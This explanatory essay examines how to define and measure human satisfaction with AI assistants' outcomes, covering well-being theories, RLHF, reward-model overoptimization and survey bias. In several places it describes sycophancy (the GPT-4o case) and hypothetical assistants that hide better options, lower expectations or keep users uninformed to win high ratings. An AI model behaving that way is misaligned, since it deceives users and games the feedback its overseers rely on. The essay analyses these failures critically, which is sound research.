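# Defining and measuring human satisfaction with outcomes as a standard for AI

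## What it means to be satisfied with an outcome

Human satisfaction is a common standard for judging artificial intelligence (AI) systems, above all the assistants that answer questions, recommend products and make bookings. These assistants are meant to give users what they want, and developers usually measure whether they do by adding up users' thumbs-up clicks, star ratings or choices between two answers. Researchers can also look at what people choose, how they feel while they live with a result, and what they think of it afterwards. These kinds of evidence can conflict, partly because of error and partly because "satisfied" has more than one meaning.

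Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant to book her a flight. It books a $620 flight with a nine-hour layover, without mentioning a $780 flight with a two-hour layover. Ana immediately rates the booking 5 out of 5. During the trip, she responds to occasional prompts on her phone to rate how she feels, and her ratings average 2 out of 5. A week later, she rates the booking 3. She has paid extra to avoid long waits before, and when she learns about the $780 flight, she says she would have taken it.

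The more expensive flight would have saved Ana seven hours for 160 dollars, about 23 dollars an hour, and both her past purchases and what she said suggest that she would have thought this a fair price. A developer who sees only her first rating will miss this and conclude that the assistant succeeded. Ana was answering a different question each time someone asked, and her 5 was honest because, given what she knew, a cheap ticket booked in a minute was a good result.

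### Feeling, verdict and fulfilled desire

The mood reports concern *felt satisfaction*, a pleasant or contented state of mind that a person has at some moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes the ordinary use of "happiness" similarly, as referring to a short-lived state, frequently a feeling of contentment. Felt satisfaction has many causes. Ana's average of 2 may be due partly to the sixth hour on an airport bench and partly to a bad night's sleep or a quarrel at home. To attribute it to the assistant, we would have to know how she would have felt on the other flight.

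Ana's two ratings express *judged satisfaction*, a person's verdict that an outcome was good enough or good for them. This verdict can differ from how the person felt at the time. People can be miserable on a mountain walk and still call it well worth doing, and Ana may have given a 3 to a trip that felt like a 2 because she weighed the money she saved against the wait. Verdicts also depend on what a person knows and what they compare the result with. Before Ana heard of the 780-dollar flight, she could not have marked the assistant down for omitting it.

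The third sense, *desire fulfilment*, means that the world is as a person wanted it to be, whether or not they know or feel it. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016) gives the standard view that a desire is fulfilled if and only if the desired state of affairs occurs. Philosophers often call this "desire satisfaction", which can be confusing because the person need not feel satisfied, as the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) warns. If Ana wanted to avoid a long wait at a price she was willing to pay, the assistant frustrated that desire when it bought the ticket, at about the time she gave it a 5. If it had bought the 780-dollar ticket without comment, it would have given her what she wanted, but she might have rated it lower because of the price.

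Philosophers disagree about which of the three, if any, makes a life go well, and a developer who has to pick a definition faces the same dispute. Official definitions do not settle it. The international usability standard, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), defines satisfaction as the extent to which a user's "physical, cognitive and emotional responses" to using a system meet that user's needs and expectations. Emotional responses sound like felt satisfaction and cognitive ones like a verdict, while a need can go unmet without the user noticing. Expectations depend on what the user knows, and a user who has heard of only one flight expects no better. The standard separately covers whether users reach their goals, under "effectiveness", so a careful evaluator could record Ana's lost hours there. The definition is serviceable as a checklist for a usability team but too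 loose as a target for a machine, because two evaluators could both follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the same booking.

### Satisfied with what?

It is also unclear what Ana was rating when she gave a 5. She may have been satisfied with the *answer*, the message that proposed the flight, which was clear and contained nothing false. She may have been satisfied with the *interaction*, the whole exchange from request to confirmation, which was quick and polite. Or she may have been rating the *outcome*, the trip itself, in which case her 5 was a prediction, because the trip had not happened yet.

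Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that an AI system's benefit to its user often lies in the consequences of what the user then decides to do, rather than in the text the system produces. Someone who rates an exchange as soon as it ends has to predict those consequences. The problem is that the AI's own words shape the prediction. Ana's assistant supplied nearly everything she knew about her options, and she relied on that knowledge when she graded it.

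One possible remedy is to score the outcome directly, as Liang and colleagues did in their experiments with simulated shoppers. A shopper who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product that fails their requirement scores −1. For anyone else, the score is the lowest price at which some option would have met the requirement, divided by the price paid. If Ana required only that she reach her destination, her flight scores 620 divided by 620, or 1, the best possible score. If she also required a short layover, the same flight scores −1, the worst possible. The rule works in a simulation because the researchers can specify what each shopper requires, whereas a real assistant has to find out.

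A second drawback of using outcomes as evidence is that they depend on much besides the assistant. Ana's trip can go well despite a careless booking, or a storm can ruin it even if the assistant chose well. A rating of the answer concerns something the assistant did, and developers can collect it within seconds, but Ana cares less about the answer than about how her trip turns out.

### From ratings to behaviour

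Satisfaction data can also change how an AI system behaves. The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains an AI to produce what people rate highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's assistants. It began with GPT-3, a language model, which is a program that learns to continue text by predicting the next word. The work then went in three steps:

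1. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses to users' requests, and the developers trained the model to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. For some 33,000 prompts, the contractors compared several of the model's responses and ranked them. The developers used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, higher where it predicts that people would prefer the response. (The formula behind that number belongs with the methods for turning answers into scores.)
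3. The language model then wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts that carried no human ratings at all. The reward model scored each response, and a training algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring responses became more likely.

Developers can repeat the last two steps, collecting fresh comparisons on the improved model. They use a reward model mostly to reduce cost. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that it keeps the reward in line with human preferences while reducing how often developers have to ask people. The method worked well enough that the contractors preferred the responses of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size.

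InstructGPT was trained on judged satisfaction with answers, and the people judging were mostly not the people who had asked. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result is aligned with the stated preferences of a specific group, mainly their contractors and researchers. Suppose a contractor judged Ana's booking in the same way, comparing a draft message that offers a flight at 620 dollars with one that explains a choice between two flights. The contractor may well prefer the second. But if both drafts leave out the more expensive flight, the contractor can't tell from reading them, and won't be the one who spends nine hours in the airport. The reward model learns to predict the preferences of someone in that position.

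### Watching a score and training on it

A developer can use a satisfaction score to *monitor* a system, checking how it is doing, or to *train* one, so that it repeats behaviour that scores well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which the same kind of data served both purposes. Before releasing a new version of ChatGPT, the company monitors it by trying it on a small number of users and looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other figures. For an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, it also added thumbs data to the reward signals used in training.

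The updated model was markedly more prone to *sycophancy*, the tendency of an AI to agree with or flatter the user instead of being truthful or giving good advice. The trial users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company trusted the users' signals, released the update, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early one, so the thumbs data may have been only part of the cause. Still, the trial relied partly on the same kind of click used in training, so it was poorly suited to detecting behavior that those clicks had encouraged. OpenAI had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

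The general principle is *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. It applies to any *proxy*, something we measure in place of what matters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) explains the mildest form. Suppose a score is the true quality of a response plus random noise, both follow a normal bell curve, and the noise varies as much as the quality does. A response that scores two points above average will then, on average, be only one point better in quality, and the other point will be noise. Under these assumptions, selecting for higher scores still improves quality, but only by half as much as it raises the score.

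Gao and colleagues observed a worse problem. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimized responses against the smaller models. The large model's scores for these responses rose at first and later fell. They fell because, under enough pressure, the optimization was finding responses that the smaller models overrated. Simple noise cannot produce that fall. For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to check a finished system against human judgments that they kept out of its training.

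Ana's 5 shows why it matters so much how a score is used. If the company only reads the ratings, a 5 is weak but real evidence of a good booking. But if the company trains the assistant to get high ratings, and users tend to be happiest on the spot when they see one cheap flight and no awkward choice, the assistant will learn to leave out the more expensive flights. More 5s will then come in, but each will be weaker evidence of a good booking than before.

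### Preferences as the aim of AI

The idea that a machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences came into AI from economics and decision theory. In Heathwood's account, early welfare economists such as A.C. Pigou held that welfare consists of states of consciousness. They measured these states indirectly, by using money to gauge people's desires. Their successors dropped the states of consciousness and treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself. AI researchers had adopted the idea that an agent is intelligent if its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. In what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the standard model of AI, people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. The weakness of this model is that people seldom manage to write down everything they care about. For example, an assistant whose only objective was to find the lowest fare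 would have done the same thing to Ana as hers did.

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposed a different aim, set out in three principles that he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences as fully as possible, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines preferences very broadly, as preferences "among lotteries over complete futures", that is, over whole ways the future might go, with the odds attached. "Behaviour" is nearly as broad, and includes choices, requests, commands and even inaction.

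This is desire fulfilment, and it gives ratings a smaller role than they have in RLHF. An assistant on Russell's plan would start by assigning probabilities to the things Ana might want, then revise them as evidence came in. Her earlier purchases would raise its estimate of the chance that she would pay 160 dollars to save seven hours. If it remained unsure, it could ask her. Her rating of 5 would be one more piece of evidence to weigh against the rest, whereas a system trained by RLHF treats predicted approval as the thing to maximize. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, nonetheless place both approaches in one family. They say this family dominates the theory and practice of making AI act on human values, and they think it has the wrong target.

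Whichever aim developers adopt, they need a way to measure satisfaction. They must define it before they can sensibly design questions and turn the answers into numbers. They can add evidence from people's choices, facial expressions, bodily responses and brain activity. They must also decide when to measure, and whether to ask what a person would endorse after learning more and thinking it over. Then they need to test whether the score measures what it should, preferably before anyone trains an AI on it. How far satisfaction can serve as the standard of an AI's success depends on how well each of these steps can be done.

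## Choosing a definition of satisfaction

A developer choosing a definition of satisfaction for Ana's assistant can borrow from philosophers' theories of what makes a life go well for the person living it. *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) sorts these theories into three kinds, a division that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes as standard. On hedonistic theories, the best thing for people is whatever would make their lives happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is whatever would best fulfil their desires. On objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want them, and Parfit's examples include knowledge and being a good parent. An objective list is an alternative to satisfaction rather than a definition of it, because it can rate a life highly even if the person living it isn't satisfied in any sense.

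*Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) points out a gap in this scheme. Hedonism centers on feelings and desire theories on wants, but none of the three kinds of theory rests on what people think of their lives. The philosopher L. W. Sumner developed a theory that does, which supplies the third definition a developer might use. All these theories concern whole lives, and a flight is a small part of a life, but they still matter to a developer because an AI would behave differently depending on which one defined its aim.

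### Pleasant experience

If satisfaction is pleasant experience, the assistant should make Ana's time as pleasant as it can. It then has a reason to look for a short layover, since airport benches are uncomfortable. It also has a reason not to tell her about the 780-dollar flight once it has bought the other ticket, because the news would only spoil her mood.

"Pleasant" itself needs a definition. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, distinguishes two definitions of pleasure that the early utilitarians conflated: a particular kind of sensation, and any experience that a person likes and wants to continue. Sumner remembers finishing a marathon with very painful leg muscles and says he would have felt cheated without the pain. He would have rated the afternoon badly if asked how much his legs hurt, but well if asked how much he minded. Parfit gives the example of Freud, who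 refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. An AI that tried to minimise pain scores would have pushed him to take the drugs.

The best-known objection to hedonism is the *experience machine*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. While you float in a tank, the machine stimulates your brain to give you the experience of writing a great novel, making a friend, or anything else you choose. Once inside, you do not know that the experiences are artificial. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life. If they do refuse, and if they are right to, then something matters to them besides how their lives feel. If we judged an AI assistant only by how Ana feels, it would succeed as much by convincing her that she had received good service as by providing it.

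Most people refuse to enter the experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's case to first-year students, and 66 out of 79 preferred reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused ignored the terms of the case, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Philosophers in a later study made such mistakes about as often as everyone else.

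A more serious doubt concerns *status quo bias*, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested for it by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and to say whether they wanted to leave. When leaving meant life in a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 chose reality. The encyclopedia cites this result as evidence of the bias but leaves out the prison, which might deter even people who value reality a great deal. Another group provides better evidence. They could leave for a real life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and only half of them wanted to go. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still thinks that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain much of the reluctance to plug in.

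The reversal is also flawed, because the machine is now the status quo and the bias favours it. Weijers tried to remove the bias with a case about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of Boris's best experiences happened in the machine. About 55 percent of students said the machine would be best for Boris from now on, 40 percentage points more than chose it in Nozick's version. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) later attributed only 12 of those points to balancing the status quo, another 12 to choosing for a stranger, which may also weaken the bias, and 16 to cutting distracting details.

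But Boris also had far more fun in the machine. Rowland (2017) therefore rewrote the case in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* so that both lives would be equally happy, and 73 out of 81 people chose reality for him. The encyclopedia calls the study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this objection and asked participants to explain their choices. Only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. This reply is fair but incomplete, since people who have to choose will often look for a reason afterwards. Even at face value, the result shows only that people prefer reality when both lives are equally happy.

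Together, the experiments suggest that most people give some weight to living in the real world and that many would give it up for enough pleasure. They value the real world partly for the other people in it. In Weijers's 2018 surveys, 42 percent of respondents thought they should accept a permanent place in a machine, compared with 68 percent of those told that their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own.

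So status quo bias weakens Nozick's argument but doesn't show that satisfaction is only a feeling. Feeling can still be the right definition when the purpose of a service is to change how someone feels. Sumner rejects hedonism but agrees that severe, lasting pain in itself makes a life much worse, and someone using an AI to manage pain has little need for a subtler standard.

### Fulfilled desire

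Desire theories can answer the experience machine, because most people want to have real friends and write real novels, and the tank gives them neither. An AI with this aim would find out what Ana wants and make it happen, giving priority to her stronger desires, and its success would not depend on her noticing.

Parfit's case of the stranger tests that last feature. Suppose you meet someone who has a disease that doctors believe is fatal, and you strongly want them to recover. You never meet again, and years later the stranger is cured without your knowing. If every fulfilled desire benefits you, the cure made your life go better. Parfit finds this implausible, and most readers will agree.

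Parfit's remedy is to count only desires about one's own life, a view he calls the *Success Theory*. His example is a parent in exile who can get no news of the children. On this theory, if an avalanche kills one of them, the parent's own life is no worse, because the desire that the children live well was about the children's lives. But if the children's lives go badly because of how the parent raised them, the parent's life has gone worse, because being a successful parent was one of its main aims. Parfit thinks this holds even if the parent never finds out. Sumner disagrees, and holds that nothing can make a life better or worse unless it affects the person's experience.

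Suppose Ana's assistant sells her travel plans to an advertiser against her wishes, and she never notices any effect. She is worse off under Parfit's theory but not under Sumner's requirement. Whichever is right about well-being, Parfit's view is safer for a developer to build into a measure, because an assistant scored only on the harms users notice can improve its score by hiding harms.

In another respect, the Success Theory is too narrow for judging an assistant. Ana might ask her assistant to pay for a stranger's treatment. If the treatment works, the assistant has done what she wanted, whether or not her own life has improved. This case is a good objection to the claim that every fulfilled desire benefits the person who has it, but a much weaker objection to the claim that an assistant succeeds when it fulfils the desires behind a request.

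Desires that the AI creates are harder to deal with. Parfit imagines someone injecting you with an addictive drug. Every morning you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which you will always have available. The injections are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and the rest of your life stays the same. If we add up fulfilled desires, weighted by strength, the addiction counts as making your life better. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) describes a similar danger in AI systems, which can become very good at satisfying wants that they helped to produce. An assistant that got Ana into the habit of checking fares 20 times a day, and answered every time, would score highly on fulfilled desires even if the habit did her no good.

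A definition of satisfaction shouldn't leave out every desire that a person would rather not have. Parfit gives the example of someone in agony, who intensely desires to be out of that state and would rather not have that desire, yet the desire plainly counts. He instead relies on *global* preferences, which concern a whole life or a large part of it. Your preference not to become an addict, for example, already takes the daily cravings into account. The assistant should therefore ask Ana whether she wants fare-checking to be part of her life, instead of counting each check as a success.

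Desires can also rest on mistakes. Heathwood gives the example of a person who longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that they have developed a severe cherry allergy. On an *informed-desire* theory, an AI should bring about what people would want if they knew the relevant facts. It would withhold the pie, and it would probably have booked Ana the 780-dollar flight. But better information can produce desires that would not benefit the person now if satisfied. Heathwood borrows an example from the philosopher James Griffin, who might want caviar if he had educated his palate but would get nothing out of it today. The usual reply is that the informed Griffin should say what he wants for his uninformed self, which raises the question of how to find out what people would endorse on reflection.

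### A favourable judgement

An AI that aimed at judged satisfaction would seek Ana's approval, and the easiest way to get it may be to keep her ignorant. *The Elements of Well-Being* observes that people can feel satisfied with their lives while being deluded about almost everything in them.

*What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen, 2008) retells the case of a deceived businessman, which philosophers often discuss. At the end of his life, the man believes that his family loves him, his neighbours respect him and his company is thriving. In fact, his wife has cheated on him, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, and his neighbours wanted his donations. His business partner has been embezzling from the firm, which will soon go bankrupt. The man sincerely judges that his life has gone very well, but most of us would not want that life.

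Sumner replies, in a 1996 book that Petersen examines, that well-being consists in *authentic* happiness. A person's approval of their life counts only if it is informed and autonomous. Approval is informed if it does not depend on false beliefs about the parts of life that matter to the person, and no further information would change it. It is autonomous if it does not come from indoctrination or from having learned to expect very little. Ana's 5 was not informed, because one fact about another flight changed her mind. An AI that aimed for her authentic approval would have had a reason to mention that flight before booking.

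Sumner accepts the businessman's own judgment of his life once he learns the truth, whether he decides that it was a farce or that it was great anyway.

Petersen finds several weaknesses in Sumner's theory. In one example, a man points a gun at your head, says he will shoot when he reaches ten, counts to ten and walks away. Your terror depended on a false belief, because the gun was a toy. On Petersen's reading of Sumner, nobody can say that those seconds were bad for you until you learn the truth and give your verdict. That is hard to accept, which suggests that feelings count for something before any judgement. Petersen also describes a person who looks back on the same period twice, fully informed both times, and reaches opposite conclusions because their values have changed. Sumner's theory does not say which verdict has authority, so anyone who uses it as a measure will have to decide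 when the person's verdict should be taken.

Petersen also wonders about a businessman who would rather not know. Many people would hesitate to tell him that his happiness does not count. Users of an assistant may likewise prefer not to hear about better fares after they have paid. The assistant can at least ask them before they pay whether they would want to be told, when asking cannot yet spoil their satisfaction.

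For bookings, purchases and advice, informed judgement seems the best definition to start with. It lets Ana weigh 160 dollars against seven hours, which a mood score cannot do, and it covers wishes she has never put into words. The toy gun and the sold travel plans show why it is not enough on its own. A developer should also record serious distress separately and check for breaches that the user cannot see. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues that AI should help people flourish, lists developers, the businesses that deploy a system, users and communities among those who could choose the definition. The choice may depend on who makes it, since a travel company that earns a commission on every quick sale may prefer a different definition from Ana's.

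### Good enough or best available

Even when Ana is informed, her "I'm satisfied" may mean either that the trip met her minimum requirements or that she could not have done better.

In the 1950s, the American economist Herbert Simon named the first standard *satisficing*, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". Someone who satisfices sets an *aspiration level*, a minimum that an option has to reach, and takes the first option that reaches it. Simon argued that people usually lack the time and information to find the best option, so stopping at a good one is often sensible. If Ana wants to arrive by Friday for under 700 dollars, she can take the 620-dollar flight and stop looking. But she should take the other flight if she wants the best one and values an hour of her time at more than 23 dollars.

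Simon's argument is weaker when a machine does the searching. Comparing 200 flights would take Ana an evening but takes her assistant very little time, so the assistant has much less reason than she does to stop at the first acceptable flight. Simon also noted that aspiration levels tend to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce, so the same ticket could satisfy Ana in one month and disappoint her in another.

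Approval alone cannot show that an outcome was the best available. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, and supposes that he would never regret either choice. If a lack of regret proved he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other, which is impossible. He suggests comparing how glad he would be of each choice. If he would be mildly glad of the party and very glad of the play, the play is better for him. Similarly, if Ana would have given 5 to either flight, her 5 doesn't show which one the assistant should have booked.

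The verdict therefore depends on the *baseline*, which is what we compare the outcome with. Suppose Ana paid 900 dollars for the same journey last year, with an equally long wait. The assistant saved her 280 dollars compared with last year, but only 160 dollars compared with the flight with the two-hour layover, and the booking took seven hours longer than that flight. Ruan prefers to ask what difference a system makes, so he would compare the booking with what Ana would have done without the assistant. If any travel website would have shown her both flights side by side, she would have been better off without the assistant.

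Expectations act as a baseline too, and they affect experience as well as judgement. Sumner points out that pain is harder to bear when it seems inevitable and easier when it seems to be a sign of recovery. If the assistant had warned Ana to expect a 12-hour wait, she might have been relieved to wait only nine. An AI can therefore raise satisfaction without improving anything, just by lowering expectations. The ISO definition is vulnerable to this because it measures a user's responses partly against their expectations. A developer who wants to use expectations as the baseline should record them before the AI can influence them.

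### A specification to fill in first

Before collecting any data, a developer can settle most of these ambiguities by writing down whose satisfaction they mean, what it is satisfaction with, at what time, based on what information, and compared with what. Ruan gives a similar but longer list for judging the value of AI to society, which includes the beneficiaries, the baseline and the time horizon, and argues that formulas should come after such choices and not conceal them.

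The first question looks trivial for Ana, but it would be harder if her employer were paying or a friend were travelling with her. The table shows two ways to fill in the specification. Both use her judgement as the definition of satisfaction and assume that the rating form labels a 3 as "acceptable".

| | Was the trip acceptable? | Was it the right flight? |
|---|---|---|
| Whose satisfaction? | Ana's | Ana's |
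| With what? | The trip that the assistant booked | The trip that the assistant booked |
| At what time? | A week after the trip | A week after the trip |
| On what information? | What she learned by taking the trip | The same, plus the other flights on sale when the assistant booked |
| Compared with what? | Her own minimum | The flight she would have chosen |
| Verdict | Satisfied: she gave it a 3 | Not satisfied: she would have paid 780 dollars for the shorter wait |

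Both definitions are defensible. The first is easy to apply to every customer, and it does not penalize the assistant for missing the perfect flight when Ana wanted only a decent one. The second accounts for Ana having relied on the assistant to search for her, with no way of knowing what it left out. Both measure the same person's satisfaction with the same thing at the same time. They lead to opposite verdicts because they differ on the last two questions, about information and comparison, and a star rating alone answers neither. A developer who waits for the ratings before answering these questions can choose whichever verdict is more convenient.

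## Asking people and turning their answers into numbers

Once a developer has defined satisfaction, the cheapest way to measure it is to ask people. Their answers are *stated preferences*, meaning what people say they want or like, whether in a rating, a comparison or their own words. The format of the question limits what Ana can report about her flight. The table shows how she might answer in five common formats a week after the trip, when she knows about the 780-dollar flight.

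| Format | Ana's answer | What the developer learns | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Up | The booking was good enough for her | How good, and by what standard |
| Five-point rating | 3 | Roughly how much she approves | What she compared it with |
| Side-by-side comparison | The 780-dollar flight | Which flight she prefers | Whether she thinks either is good |
| Willingness to pay | Up to 200 dollars more for the short layover | How strongly she prefers it | What 200 dollars is worth to her |
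| Free text | "Fine, but nobody told me about the other flight" | Her reasons | What number to record |

### Ratings, comparisons and prices

The format can also change which outcome appears better. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual chatbot responses. Separately, they had people compare the same responses in pairs and pick the better one or call them equal. The response with the higher score should win the direct comparison, but the two methods agreed on only 41 percent of 500 pairs. Most of the disagreements were mild, since in 45 percent of the pairs one method produced a tie and the other a winner. When both methods produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

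Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people. Even when everyone used side-by-side comparison, a fourth person matched the majority of three others only about 63 percent of the time, counting half a match when only the fourth person or only the majority called a tie. Scores also cluster near the top of the scale, with about 80 percent of responses above the midpoint of 4 and many at the maximum of 7. Someone who has given a good response a 7 can't score a better one higher, but can still pick the better one in a comparison.

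The choice of format also affected which training data appeared better in evaluations of AI systems. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from the language model GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to choose the best of 64 responses. Human judges evaluated the chosen responses against those of a reference system. When the judges made comparisons, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11 percentage points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5. When the judges gave scores, the model trained on comparisons raised it by 4 points and the one trained on scores by 5.

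Neither format shows how much an improvement matters. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine one model that corrects a dangerous medical error in one answer and a second model that has slightly better style in two others. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although almost anyone would prefer the first. They prove that no training method based only on comparisons can always find the model people most prefer.

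One way to measure how much people prefer one response to another is to ask what they would pay for the better one. In one study, five labelers compared more than 25,000 pairs of responses and stated how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace the worse response with the better one. This took them only 6 to 10 percent longer than plain comparisons. They would pay a lot to replace a reply that contained only a spreadsheet error message, and almost nothing to replace an adequate explanation of "nuclear family" with a more polished one. A model trained on these prices predicted new ones with less than half the squared error of a model trained on comparisons, so the prices were not just noise. But the labelers never spent real money, so their stated prices may not match what they would actually pay. Prices can also depend on wealth. A richer traveller might offer 500 dollars for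 the same relief for which Ana would offer 200.

Free text can reveal things the developer never thought to ask about. When Bansal and colleagues asked for explanations of some contradictory results, they found that people comparing two responses preferred the dense one because the other was dull, while people giving scores marked the same response down for being dense. But somebody has to interpret the text. Ana's complaint about the other flight could be read as a report of a failed booking or as a minor grumble about a good one. What she writes also may not match what she would choose.

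### How the question shapes the answer

All of these formats assume that people have an opinion to report. Often they don't, and they answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such answers in two sets of ratings collected for AI research. In one set, a person rated the same exchange three times, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help, and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. For one in five pairs of nearly identical exchanges in that set, the same rater gave scores at least 15 points apart.

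Wording also affects ratings. In the second dataset, people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests they considered equivalent, and 17 percent of raters' scores for these differed by more than 30 points.

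A large sample would average out such errors if they were random. But the less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the others, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. The scale may explain part of this, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

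The order of the options on a form may also affect people's answers. MeasuringU's *Are people more likely to select response options* describes an experiment by Chan in which four of five questions received higher average ratings when the positive options came first. However, everyone answered the positive-first form five weeks before the other one, so time could also have caused the difference. A developer can avoid this problem by giving each user one of the two orders at random.

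People also adjust their answers to what they think a system can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), participants compared pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. The researchers led some participants to believe different things about the car's abilities, which changed the driving they preferred. Similarly, Ana might forgive a nine-hour layover if she thought her assistant could search only one airline.

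People sometimes agree on the facts but read the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Asking each person twice will not reveal this difference, because each may answer consistently according to their own reading. Developers sometimes train raters to read a question in one way, but this needs care. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) argues that feedback reflects both people's underlying preferences and the interface used to collect it, and that a suitable interface can bring people's answers closer to the pattern a mathematical model expects. The model will then fit the data better partly because people have changed how they answer.

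Finally, the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users like their bookings and 200 dislike them. If one in 20 satisfied users clicks thumbs up and one in five dissatisfied users clicks thumbs down, the developer will receive 40 of each and measure 50 percent approval, although the true figure is 80 percent. Collecting more clicks will not correct this error, but asking a random sample of users and following up with those who don't reply can reduce it. Paid raters answer every question, but they are seldom the system's users. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as an open question whether preferences collected from professionals apply to the people who will use the system.

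### From comparisons to scores

Reward models usually turn comparisons into scores by means of the *Bradley-Terry model*. To derive it, give every option a positive strength, and assume that an option's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the combined strength. If flight A has a strength of 3 and flight B a strength of 1, A wins three times out of four. Now write each strength as exp(r), which means the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power r. The score r can be any number, positive or negative, and the strength will still be positive. The assumption becomes:

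P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The right-hand side is the *logistic function* of the gap r(A) − r(B). It equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A pulls ahead. Solving for the gap gives the natural logarithm of the odds:

r(A) − r(B) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

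If 75 percent of people prefer A to B, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap between their scores is ln 3, or about 1.10. Gaps add up, which makes the model testable. If two thirds of people also prefer B to a third flight, C, then B leads C by ln 2, or about 0.69. A should then lead C by 1.79, so 86 percent of people should prefer A to C. If only half do, no set of scores will fit all three results.

Developers train a reward model by adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With a gap of 1.10, the penalty is 0.29 when someone picks A and 1.39 when someone picks B. If people pick A three times as often as B, a gap of 1.10 gives the lowest total penalty.

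The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to both does not change the prediction. Scores of 1.10 and 0 predict that 75 percent will prefer A, and so do scores of 11.10 and 10. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether either outcome was good. Ana would reliably choose a 20-hour layover over a 30-hour one, so the shorter layover would earn the higher score even though she would hate both. One way to set a zero point is to include "I would rather not travel" among the options. Flights that score above it are then at least better than staying at home.

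The size of the gap can also mislead, because it measures how reliably people choose A rather than how much they gain from it. Whitfill and Slocum observe that nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, and nearly everyone would choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice. The model would give both improvements a similar gap. A gap of 1.10 could also describe one traveller who picks A three times in four, or four travellers of whom three always pick A and one always picks B. Datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, which is not enough to distinguish these cases.

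### Why average ratings are fragile

Ratings may avoid both problems, since a low number indicates a bad outcome and the distance between two numbers can indicate how much better one outcome was. But a one-point difference may not mean the same amount everywhere on the scale. Averaging ratings makes sense only if the scale is *cardinal*, meaning that equal distances between numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured, like degrees on a thermometer. On an *ordinal* scale, the numbers give only an order, like finishing places in a race.

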